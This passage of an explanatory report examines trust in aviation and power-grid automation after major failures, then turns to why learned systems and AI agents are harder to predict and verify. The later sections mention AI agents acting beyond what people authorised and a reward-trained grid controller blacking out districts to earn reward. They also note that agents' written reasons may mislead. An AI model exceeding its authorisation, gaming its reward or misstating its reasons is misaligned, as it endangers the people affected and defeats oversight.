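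The pilots looked for alternatives more often when the program rated a landing as riskier. When it rated a landing as low-risk, they did so in about 38 percent of cases, half as often as without an explanation. When it rated the best available landing as high-risk, they kept looking for something better about three-quarters of the time. They seem to have trusted its risk ratings without trusting it to find the best landing.

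According to the paper's abstract, pilots agreed with the recommendations more as transparency increased, but that effect was not statistically significant. A bigger limitation is that the program always recommended the airport that was best by its own calculation, so the experiment could not show whether explanations would help pilots catch a bad recommendation. In the experiment, explanations raised trust and reduced checking. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the program is wrong.

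### What keeps trust accurate

Time spent with a machine is not enough to teach operators when to trust it. It helps if the machine keeps failing in the same places. British controllers can discount a false alert because their tool goes wrong in situations they recognise. In the complacency experiment, the constant-reliability group used its automation for more than an hour and a half before it shut down, and still checked it badly. The automation missed the same number of malfunctions in every block, but at unpredictable times, so there was no pattern to learn, and a steady failure rate by itself can make people stop looking.

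Operators also need to find out about the errors. In both the complacency experiment and Skitka's, a fault that the participant missed disappeared after ten seconds, and nothing on the screen showed that it had been missed. People can hardly correct for mistakes they never see, so these experiments may exaggerate how badly operators do in jobs where a missed problem soon becomes obvious. They are a better guide to jobs where missed problems can stay hidden. For example, a pilot who accepts a mediocre diversion and lands safely will probably never learn that another airport was better.

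Sharing experience makes rare errors easier to learn about. Suppose that a tool goes wrong in a situation that a controller meets once in 1,000 shifts. A controller who works 200 shifts a year would see the error about once in five years, but a group of 30 would see it about six times a year between them and could warn each other. But habits spread the same way. Controllers told Procter and Rouncefield that different watches use the same equipment differently, and no one has checked which watch's habits suit it best. Colleagues can also only pass on weaknesses that one of them has met, so they can't warn the first crew to see a failure that happens once in the life of a fleet.

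## What happens to trust when automation fails?

The first crew to meet a rare failure has no colleagues who can warn them about it, but investigators can warn everyone who comes after. Whether people keep trusting the automation depends partly on what the investigators find and how soon somebody fixes the problem. The causes and repairs of five well-known failures since 2003 are much better documented than their effects on trust, and hardly anyone had measured trust before the failures happened.

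### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on autopilot, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became wrong. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, records that the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The automatic thrust then disconnected too, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in limits. The Flight Safety Foundation said the system had reacted "as designed".

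The aircraft was still flyable, and its speed displays agreed again after about a minute. By then, the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed and slowed until it stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall had deepened. The computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

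In the previous six months this co-pilot had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings, or one landing every 23 hours of flying. Long-haul pilots spend most of the time in between watching an autopilot. Both co-pilots had practised for the loss of airspeed readings in a simulator, but not at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover in 1983. But other A330 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the handover didn't make the crash inevitable.

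Within months of the crash, regulators ordered airlines to replace the suspect probes. Searchers found the wreckage only in April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres. BEA issued its final report in July 2012 and made 41 recommendations in all. According to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), they included better cockpit design and pilot training.

Evidence about trust afterwards is indirect. Airlines kept buying the A330. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, which suggests that regulators had lost some confidence in pilots' ability to take over from the autopilot, but little in the autopilot itself.

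### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older models. When a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Each push could last almost ten seconds. The pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

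The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, two steps below catastrophic, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply. For this classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. It did not properly allow for the other alarms the same faulty sensor would set off.

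On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS, which was pushing the nose down, more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

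Boeing had done much of the certification work itself, as US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become during development. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. The training and the manuals left MCAS out, so most pilots heard of it only after the first crash.

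China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020. MCAS, the automated flight-control system involved in both crashes, now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the wing angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers and required them to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA.

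### Who came back to the MAX?

In 2019, Boeing's own surveys, which The New York Times obtained, found that about 40 percent of regular flyers were unwilling to fly on the MAX. In December 2020, around the time the plane returned to service, more than half of the American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said, after hearing about its safety problems, that they would probably avoid it.

Passengers' behaviour is harder to interpret. American Airlines put the MAX back into service on 29 December 2020 and let customers change flights if they did not want to fly on it. The pandemic had already emptied most flights, so total bookings can't show how many people avoided the MAX. Many passengers also don't know which type of aircraft they have booked. Ryanair and Southwest ordered more MAXs within months and United ordered 200 in June 2021, so airlines evidently expected passengers to come back.

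In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The travel site Kayak then reported a fifteenfold rise in use of its filter for excluding the aircraft. Kayak did not say how many people had used the filter before, so the rise may represent a small share of travellers. The failure had nothing to do with MCAS, but it seems to have revived the old distrust, which suggests that years of uneventful flights had not removed it.

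Pilots complained mainly about the manufacturer. At a meeting in November 2018, pilots from American Airlines' union told Boeing that crews should have known MCAS was on the aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the crashes had damaged trust in the automation's purpose as well as its performance, and new software could restore only trust in its performance.

Regulators' trust in each other fell too. European and Canadian authorities had largely accepted the FAA's findings on American aircraft, but they reviewed the MAX themselves before letting it fly. Europe waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025, almost six years later.

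### Six thousand A320s in a weekend

On 30 October 2025 an A320 suddenly pitched down in flight. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identified the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark, and Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) cites 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa.

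Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The weakness was in one of the elevator aileron computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the worst case, according to Clyde & Co, the elevators could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft flew again. The order took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to FLYER (2025).

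Industry sources said the recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family in service (ARY News, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed modification.

Airbus and the regulators went from a single non-fatal event to an almost complete repair in about a month, whereas the FAA had left the MAX flying for four and a half months after a crash that killed 189 people. But the A320 was much easier to repair. The weakness came with a recent software version, which Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* names as L104. Most aircraft only needed to go back to the previous version, while Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to restore.

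The recall is probably better evidence about the trust of regulators and airlines than about that of passengers, who mostly experienced it as a delay. Airlines accepted a costly interruption on one of the busiest US travel weekends of the year because Airbus and EASA told them it was necessary.

### The alarm that failed silently

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, a software fault stalled the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The program normally sounded an alarm and displayed a message when a line tripped or a voltage went out of range. The operators received no warning that it had stopped.

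The grid was still within its operating limits at that time, according to BTW Media, which draws on the official chronology. FirstEnergy lost its first high-voltage line to a tree 51 minutes later, at 15:05, and two more in the next 36 minutes. A fourth, the Sammis–Star line, tripped shortly after 16:05, and the failure then spread too fast for anyone to stop. The blackout affected 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (Shepard 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*).

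The operators made an omission error, like the students in Skitka's experiment. They took the alarms' silence to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they had other clues. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that one operator was worried enough about low voltage to ask power plants for support at 13:13, before the alarms failed. Neighbouring companies phoned that afternoon to report trouble. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had crashed but did not tell the operators. The regional coordinator should have noticed too, but its state estimator was out of use for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on.

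The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The operator at Consolidated Edison had faced a similar choice in 1965, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had one. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blamed the people and organisations responsible for the alarm program and the tree, rather than the program or the tree itself. This slightly understates the importance of the alarm failure, because a working alarm would have given the operators about an hour to act after the first line was lost. But it is fair to ask why the company had no way of knowing that its alarms had failed.

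The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) made 46 recommendations, the first of which was to make reliability rules compulsory, with substantial penalties. US rules became enforceable in 2007. Since 2018, NERC has also required a more direct remedy, a separate monitor in control rooms that alerts operators when the alarm program itself has failed. This helps operators calibrate their trust, since they can rely on silence only if they know the alarm is working.

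### What worked in Spain and Portugal, and what did not

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Grid companies control voltage with reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth and delivers no net energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid, can absorb it and lower voltage.

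Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their absorption of reactive power $Q$ was a fixed fraction of their output $P$:

$$Q = kP$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a solar plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 megavars of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10, and voltage rises. A plant under voltage control would instead absorb more as voltage rose, following something like $Q = K(V - V_{\text{set}})$, where $Q$ is the reactive power absorbed, $V$ is the actual voltage and $V_{\text{set}}$ is the desired voltage.

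That morning, operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation on the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. From 12:32, wind and solar plants cut their output and voltage climbed further. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts in the next two seconds. Each loss removed some absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

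| Part of the system | What it did | As designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Underfrequency load shedding | Disconnected customers but could not stop the collapse | Yes, but for a different kind of emergency |
| Protection on the lines to France | Separated Spain once it fell out of step, and the rest of Europe kept running | Yes |
| Wind and solar plants' reactive power | Followed output and ignored voltage | Yes, under the Spanish rules |
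| Some large conventional plants | Absorbed less reactive power than the rules asked for | No |
| Overvoltage protection at some plants | Tripped too early or without the required delay | No, because of wrong settings |
| Shunt reactors | Waited for operators to connect them, with about 58 percent of capacity in use at 12:32 | Yes, but too slow |

Load shedding addresses a shortage of power. It could not remove the excess voltage here, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the experts found the defence plans met their requirements but could not stop the collapse. Some protective devices operated as set, but their settings did not suit the grid, as happened at Niagara in 1965.

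The rules also left little room for error, because Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts and required some plants to stay connected only up to that same level. Elsewhere in Europe the normal upper limit is 420 kilovolts. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the experts' conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronization with the European grid even with significantly more inertia.

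The experts recommended more automation, including automatic control of the shunt reactors, voltage control at wind and solar plants, and defence plans that react to fast changes in voltage. The operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time, and pv magazine reports that they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what the plants supplied.

The public seems to have wanted repairs too. Spain's public polling institute interviewed 1,752 people in the two days after the blackout, and 44 percent chose modernising the grid when asked how to prevent another one (CIS's *El 88,2% valora positivamente el comportamiento cívico durante el apagón* (2025)). About 46 percent thought the cause was an accident or a fault in the electricity system, and 27 percent suspected a deliberate act such as a cyberattack. Most respondents, 78 percent, said they had not been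 afraid.

Nearly 60 percent of respondents said the government had given too little information that day, and they most often said an explanation of the causes was missing. The published results don't include a question on trust in the grid, and there is no earlier survey to compare them with. People also had little chance to show distrust through their behaviour, since they could hardly go without the grid once it was back.

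### How the repair works

An accident weakens the grounds for trust based on performance, because the record is now worse. A good investigation can restore the grounds for trust based on process by showing how the failure happened, which gives people a reason to think the next flight will differ from the last one. The investigation has this effect only if outsiders believe the investigators and someone is required to act on the findings.

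International rules govern how aircraft accidents are investigated. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of its manufacturer and airline take part. For a crash in international waters, as with Air France 447, the country of registration leads. The sole aim is to prevent accidents. The BEA states at the start of its report that it does not apportion blame. Leaving blame to the courts makes it easier for witnesses to talk. Investigators publish their findings, but usually only regulators can enforce them, by ordering every airline to modify an aircraft, as EASA did with the A320, or by changing procedures worldwide, as they did after Überlingen.

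Independent investigators can still disagree. In 2022, Ethiopia published its final report on the second MAX crash, and the American and French investigators objected that it included too little about the crew's performance.

Europe's grid investigations are newer and less independent. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), grid companies from unaffected countries led the 49-member panel, but it also included people from the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator. Both organizations had an interest in the outcome. The panel published its facts after five months and its conclusions after eleven. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it complained that negotiations over access to data had delayed its work.

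If operators report near misses, problems can be fixed before they cause an accident. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from anyone in aviation. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

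Grid companies have less of this. NERC collects reports of every relay misoperation in North America, but the Iberian panel had to recommend that European grid companies routinely check why a power plant disconnected unexpectedly during normal operation. Such checks might have found the wrong settings in Spain before the blackout. The warning applies beyond Iberia. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid split off after an overloaded line tripped. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) found that load shedding could not save the separated area because too little generation was left inside it.

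### Does it take deaths to expose weak oversight?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that this system makes regulators look diligent after an accident when they should have acted before it. Aircraft makers had known for years about problems with certain pitot probes, according to News Tribune, but regulators ordered them replaced only after Air France 447 crashed. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. Some American pilots had also complained about the MAX and its manual in confidential reports that autumn.

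Even plentiful information can go unused. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 85 earlier occasions, in just over three years of records, when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there. Nobody had acted on the pattern, although the reports and radar data existed.

Spain had a similar problem. Its regulator, the CNMC, reported signs of rule-breaking by electricity companies, some of it long-standing (González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). The main voltage-control procedure dated from 2000, and the CNMC approved a new version soon after the blackout. Red Eléctrica blames the CNMC for the delay, while the CNMC says the existing tools were sufficient (Cándido, in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables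 sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*). Neither is a neutral judge of the other, because both had known about the old procedure.

By May 2026 the CNMC had opened 66 cases. It proposed its first fines that December, for minor infractions that carry a maximum of €600,000 each (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). It rated only three cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). The CNMC called the recovery from the blackout swift and effective, but found that nobody had ever fully tested the process and that some power stations in the plan were unavailable when operators needed them (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

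Defenders of the aviation system can point to its long-run safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding an airliner in 1968–1977 had about a one in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack. In 2018–2022 the chance was one in 13.7 million, nearly forty times lower, even though that period includes both MAX crashes. Death tolls vary a lot from year to year. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. In 2025 one Air India crash killed almost as many.

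Investigation and repair cannot explain all of the fall in risk, because engines, weather forecasts and training improved over the same period. But the risk probably could not have fallen so far, for so long, if the industry had kept repeating its accidents. Ground proximity warnings are a fairly clear example, since crashes of working aircraft into terrain became much rarer after regulators required them.

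The average can still hide a dangerous aircraft. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it, which works out at about four fatal crashes per million flights. The figure for airliners in general was around 0.2. If one flight in a hundred was on a MAX, the overall rate would have been

$$0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 4 \approx 0.24$$

per million. A type twenty times as dangerous as the rest would have raised the average by only a fifth, which is within the normal variation from year to year. The long-run record therefore justifies a passenger in boarding an airliner without checking its type. It does not excuse a regulator, who has the figures for each type and the power to ground one.

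The grid has no comparable record. North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003, but such events are too rare to give a meaningful rate. Outside major storms and similar events, American customers lose power for about two hours a year on average, and that figure changed little over the 2010s. Most of that time is due to faults on local lines, so the figure is a poor measure of whether the automation that protects the whole grid has become safer.

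## In what ways is AI less predictable than this automation?

Conventional automation is predictable in the sense that someone who knows its rules can work out what it will do in a case nobody has tried. After the 1965 blackout and the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could identify the faulty setting or sensor logic, and engineers could say how the system would behave once they had changed it. Learned systems are harder to predict, for several reasons. Fewer of these reasons apply to a small neural network on an aircraft than to an AI agent, a system built on a large language model that plans steps and acts through software tools.

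### Seven properties

A learned system usually has no complete specification like the one behind heading mode. Luettig and colleagues point out that its training data take the place of one.

AI is less predictable when conditions in use differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Luettig and colleagues built a program that learned to tell LEDs apart by how their voltage varies with the current. Its confidence scores for the devices it knows always add up to 100 percent, so if a mechanic connects a motor instead, the program still picks one of those devices. Sending lamp commands to the wrong device could start a fire, which the researchers rate as catastrophic. They therefore added a second network that compresses each voltage curve and rebuilds it. A poor copy suggests an unfamiliar device, and the system then refuses to classify it. This helps, but the second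 network also learned from examples and can be wrong.

Small changes in an AI system's input can cause abrupt changes in its output. This also happens in conventional automation. The relay at the Beck plant did nothing just below 375 megawatts and tripped just above, but an engineer had chosen that threshold and others could look it up, whereas nobody chooses where a neural network's thresholds lie. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove how networks behave. One set of checks used small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, turned the versions into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around them. The best programs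 proved that 418 of the 1,080 boxes contained no misclassified point and found a misclassified point in each of the other 662, although the networks had been trained to avoid such errors. The boxes also contain points that match no real sentence, so the result probably exaggerates how easily rewording a sentence would cause an error.

Language models usually also vary their answers to the same question. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next word, and the program then picks a word at random with probability

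$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the program picks the better one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. Near zero it almost always picks the better one, so users can remove most of this randomness if the supplier lets them change the setting.

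A network without that random step gives the same output for the same input on the same computer. On another computer, rounding may differ slightly, which can put an input very close to a threshold on the other side of it. The contest's organisers had to keep the software version and the type of computer the same to make such borderline cases repeatable.

Updates can also make AI less predictable. Retraining can shift every parameter at once, so correcting one answer may change others that nobody has checked. A company that rents a language model over the internet may not control when the model is updated.

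It is also hard to find out why a learned system did something, because its parameters don't explain its actions the way a relay's settings do. An AI agent will write out its reasons on request, but these may not be a better explanation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power systems and three other fields, distinguishes testable explanations from rationalisations made after the outcome.

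A system that pursues a goal may reach it by means its designers did not intend. In 2026 several AI agents acted beyond what people had authorised.

| Property | Small fixed network | Grid controller trained by trial and error | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Usually, though a few networks copy an existing table | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Yes, but tools can often measure it | Yes | Yes, including to wording |
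| Varied output for the same input | No | Usually not, once training ends | Usually |
| Behaviour that changes with updates | Only after retraining | After retraining, or constantly if it learns in use | Often, sometimes when the supplier chooses |
| Reasons that nobody can read off | Yes | Yes | Yes, and its written reasons may mislead |
| Unintended means to a goal | No, it only imitates examples | Yes | Yes |

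### A collision-avoidance table in 45 networks

A small fixed network avoids the random answers and the unwanted shortcuts, but it can still be hard to predict. The best-studied case in aviation is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a 2-gigabyte table that stored the score of each possible manoeuvre for a very large number of encounters. To save memory, they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify them in *Reluplex*.

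Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers trained a separate network for each of 45 combinations of the last two. Each network has 300 internal nodes and about 13,000 parameters. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. After training, the network doesn't change, and the same inputs always produce the same scores.

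Engineers can check a table entry by entry. A network also accepts all the values between those entries, and they have no rule for working out its answers to them. Earlier certification work simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out a fault between the simulated cases.

They looked for a proof instead. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

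$$y = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Once we know which nodes are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. A standard method, the simplex algorithm, can then determine whether any input in a given region breaks a rule. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ on–off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The Reluplex program avoids checking them all. It starts by letting nodes violate the equation above, repairs the violations one at a time, and considers "on" and "off" separately only for nodes that repeatedly need repair. Often, it had to do this for only about a tenth of the nodes. If the program finds no input that breaks the rule, the rule holds for every input in the region.

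Katz and colleagues tested ten rules. They proved that 42 networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved a rule about distant, slower aircraft on 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but the program ran out of time on the other four. One rule failed on an input where a network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

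In another failure, the researchers had written the wrong rule. It said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, and the program found inputs that broke it on 35 networks. The behaviour was acceptable, however, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when that was to turn. Such mistakes are easy to make when a system's requirements are written after its behaviour is established.

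They also measured how sensitive one network was to small changes around five arbitrary inputs. At one of them, a change of 0.05 in the network's scaled inputs could alter its advice, but a change of 0.025 could not. At another, even a change of 0.1 could not alter the advice, though proving this took four hours.

None of this shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work, which would have to combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft move.

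### How large a network can tools check?

Testing each of the ten rules on the networks it applies to takes 186 checks. In the 2026 contest, three tools reached an answer on every check within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The rule held in 139 checks and failed in 47. In 2017, testing just the rule about distant aircraft took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

Tools can now handle much larger networks too. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that VGG16 obeys all 18 rules the contest set for it. But each rule concerns a single photograph and requires only that VGG16 not change its answer when particular pixels change slightly.

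Even small networks can be hard to check. The contest also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The winning tool settled just 123 of 200 checks on them. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 rules held. That may be right, but the designers of these checks had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample, so a false report of success would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the contest.

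A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The winner received one penalty in the 3,373 checks of the main contest, and the runner-up received none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Researchers still cannot prove most properties of larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that the next word from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would stay the same under tiny changes to its input. The method relies on a safety multiplier, and when this was set to 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. A multiplier of 2 produced no errors in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but at one size of change it cut the share of certified cases from 54 to 40 percent. A multiplier chosen because it worked in 450 trials gives weaker assurance than the ACAS Xu proofs.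 Even a perfect certificate for the next word would reveal little about what an agent does over hundreds of steps.

Many important rules are also hard to write down, and faster tools won't solve that. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "the other aircraft is directly ahead" is easy to express, but nobody has a formula for all possible pictures of a taxiway. Researchers worked around this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. They attached a second network that generates the pictures, so the inputs to check were the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 checks, and 59 rules held. But the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can produce, which may not include those taken through a dirty lens.

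Proofs about distribution shift have a similar limit, because researchers have to know which shift to model. In the contest, they knew the digits would be slanted, so they could set 72 checks on whether a network still recognises handwritten digits after a generator slants them. The network passed 64.

### What is left of DO-178C?

The software standard DO-178C assumes that a program's behaviour is in its code. The code that runs an ACAS Xu network is short. It multiplies, adds, replaces negative sums with zero and repeats this for the next layer, so a single test encounter runs every line. The only decision that matters is whether a sum is negative, and with 300 nodes one test will nearly always produce both answers. That decision has only one condition, so the stricter coverage measure for level A adds nothing. The developers could therefore get a perfect coverage score from one encounter,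 even if the network were filled with random numbers.

| Step in the standard | Conventional program | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requirements to code | Particular lines implement each requirement | The same few lines serve every requirement |
| Remove code that no requirement explains | Reviewers can find it and delete it | Nobody can tell which parameters are surplus |
| Review the code | A reader can spot "or" in place of "and" | A reader can check the arithmetic but not the behaviour |
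| Measure test coverage | Reveals logic that the tests missed | One test can earn full marks |
| Test against the requirements | Useful | Useful, but says less about untested inputs |
| Check running time | Can be difficult | Usually easy, because the amount of calculation is fixed |

Developers could require tests that switch every node both on and off. These would exercise the network more thoroughly, but no requirement corresponds to a node, so they would not restore the link between requirements and software that the standard depends on.

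For ACAS Xu, engineers can compare the networks with the original table, which gives a correct answer for each of its entries, and use proofs to check the gaps between entries. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such table, and most proposals for AI in aircraft are more like the runway network than ACAS Xu.

### Learned controllers and agents on the grid

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, normally in a simulator. At each step $t$, the controller sees the state of the grid $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the simulator returns a number, the reward $r$. Training adjusts the controller's parameters to increase the expected total,

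$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The designers choose the reward but not the actions, so the controller may earn the reward by means they didn't intend. Suppose it loses one point for every five minutes a line is overloaded, and a flat five points for disconnecting a district. It loses six points for a half-hour overload, so training will favour blacking out the district instead, even if the designers meant that as a last resort and an operator would have found another way to relieve the line. The designers can raise the penalty for disconnecting a district, but then the controller may leave a dangerous overload in place for longer. The reward has to weigh every such trade-off correctly, including the ones nobody thought of.

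RTE, the French grid company, has held competitions since 2019 in which programs try to keep a simulated grid running. Strong entries have usually combined learning with ordinary rules, such as leaving the grid alone while every line is well within its limits, or simulating an action before taking it.

Other learned programs imitate a conventional solver. Finding the cheapest way to run a grid while respecting the full physics of alternating current is slow, and a network trained on solved cases can estimate the answer almost at once. It typically fails by giving a slightly impossible answer, for example one in which the power flowing into a substation does not equal the power flowing out. Ladner and colleagues include 69 checks on such networks, which have up to 680,000 parameters. Each check varies demand around a known case and tests whether the worst violation of a limit on power balance,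 line flows, plant output or voltage stays within a tolerance. The best tool settled 68 of the checks, finding that the violation stayed within the tolerance in 62 and exceeded it in 6. The benchmark's designers had chosen settings at which a simple search for bad inputs found none, so ordinary testing could easily have missed those six.

This is a good result for verification, but the networks satisfy the physics only within a tolerance, and each proof covers only demand close to one known case. A grid that has gained several large solar plants since the training data were collected may be far from any known case.

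AI agents would do work more like a grid engineer's, such as reading a request to repair a line, running simulations and drafting the switching steps. Al-Refai and colleagues stress that agents, unlike traditional automation, can create new sequences of actions and change tactics. Errors can build up from step to step, and some actions can't be undone. When several agents work together, a minor error by one can spread to the others.

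If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it will complete a 50-step job without error with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so this is pessimistic for an agent with that error rate. But some errors are hard for an agent to notice while it is doing the task. If it wrongly records a switch as open at the third step, the rest of its plan may be consistent with that record and still endanger the repair crew.

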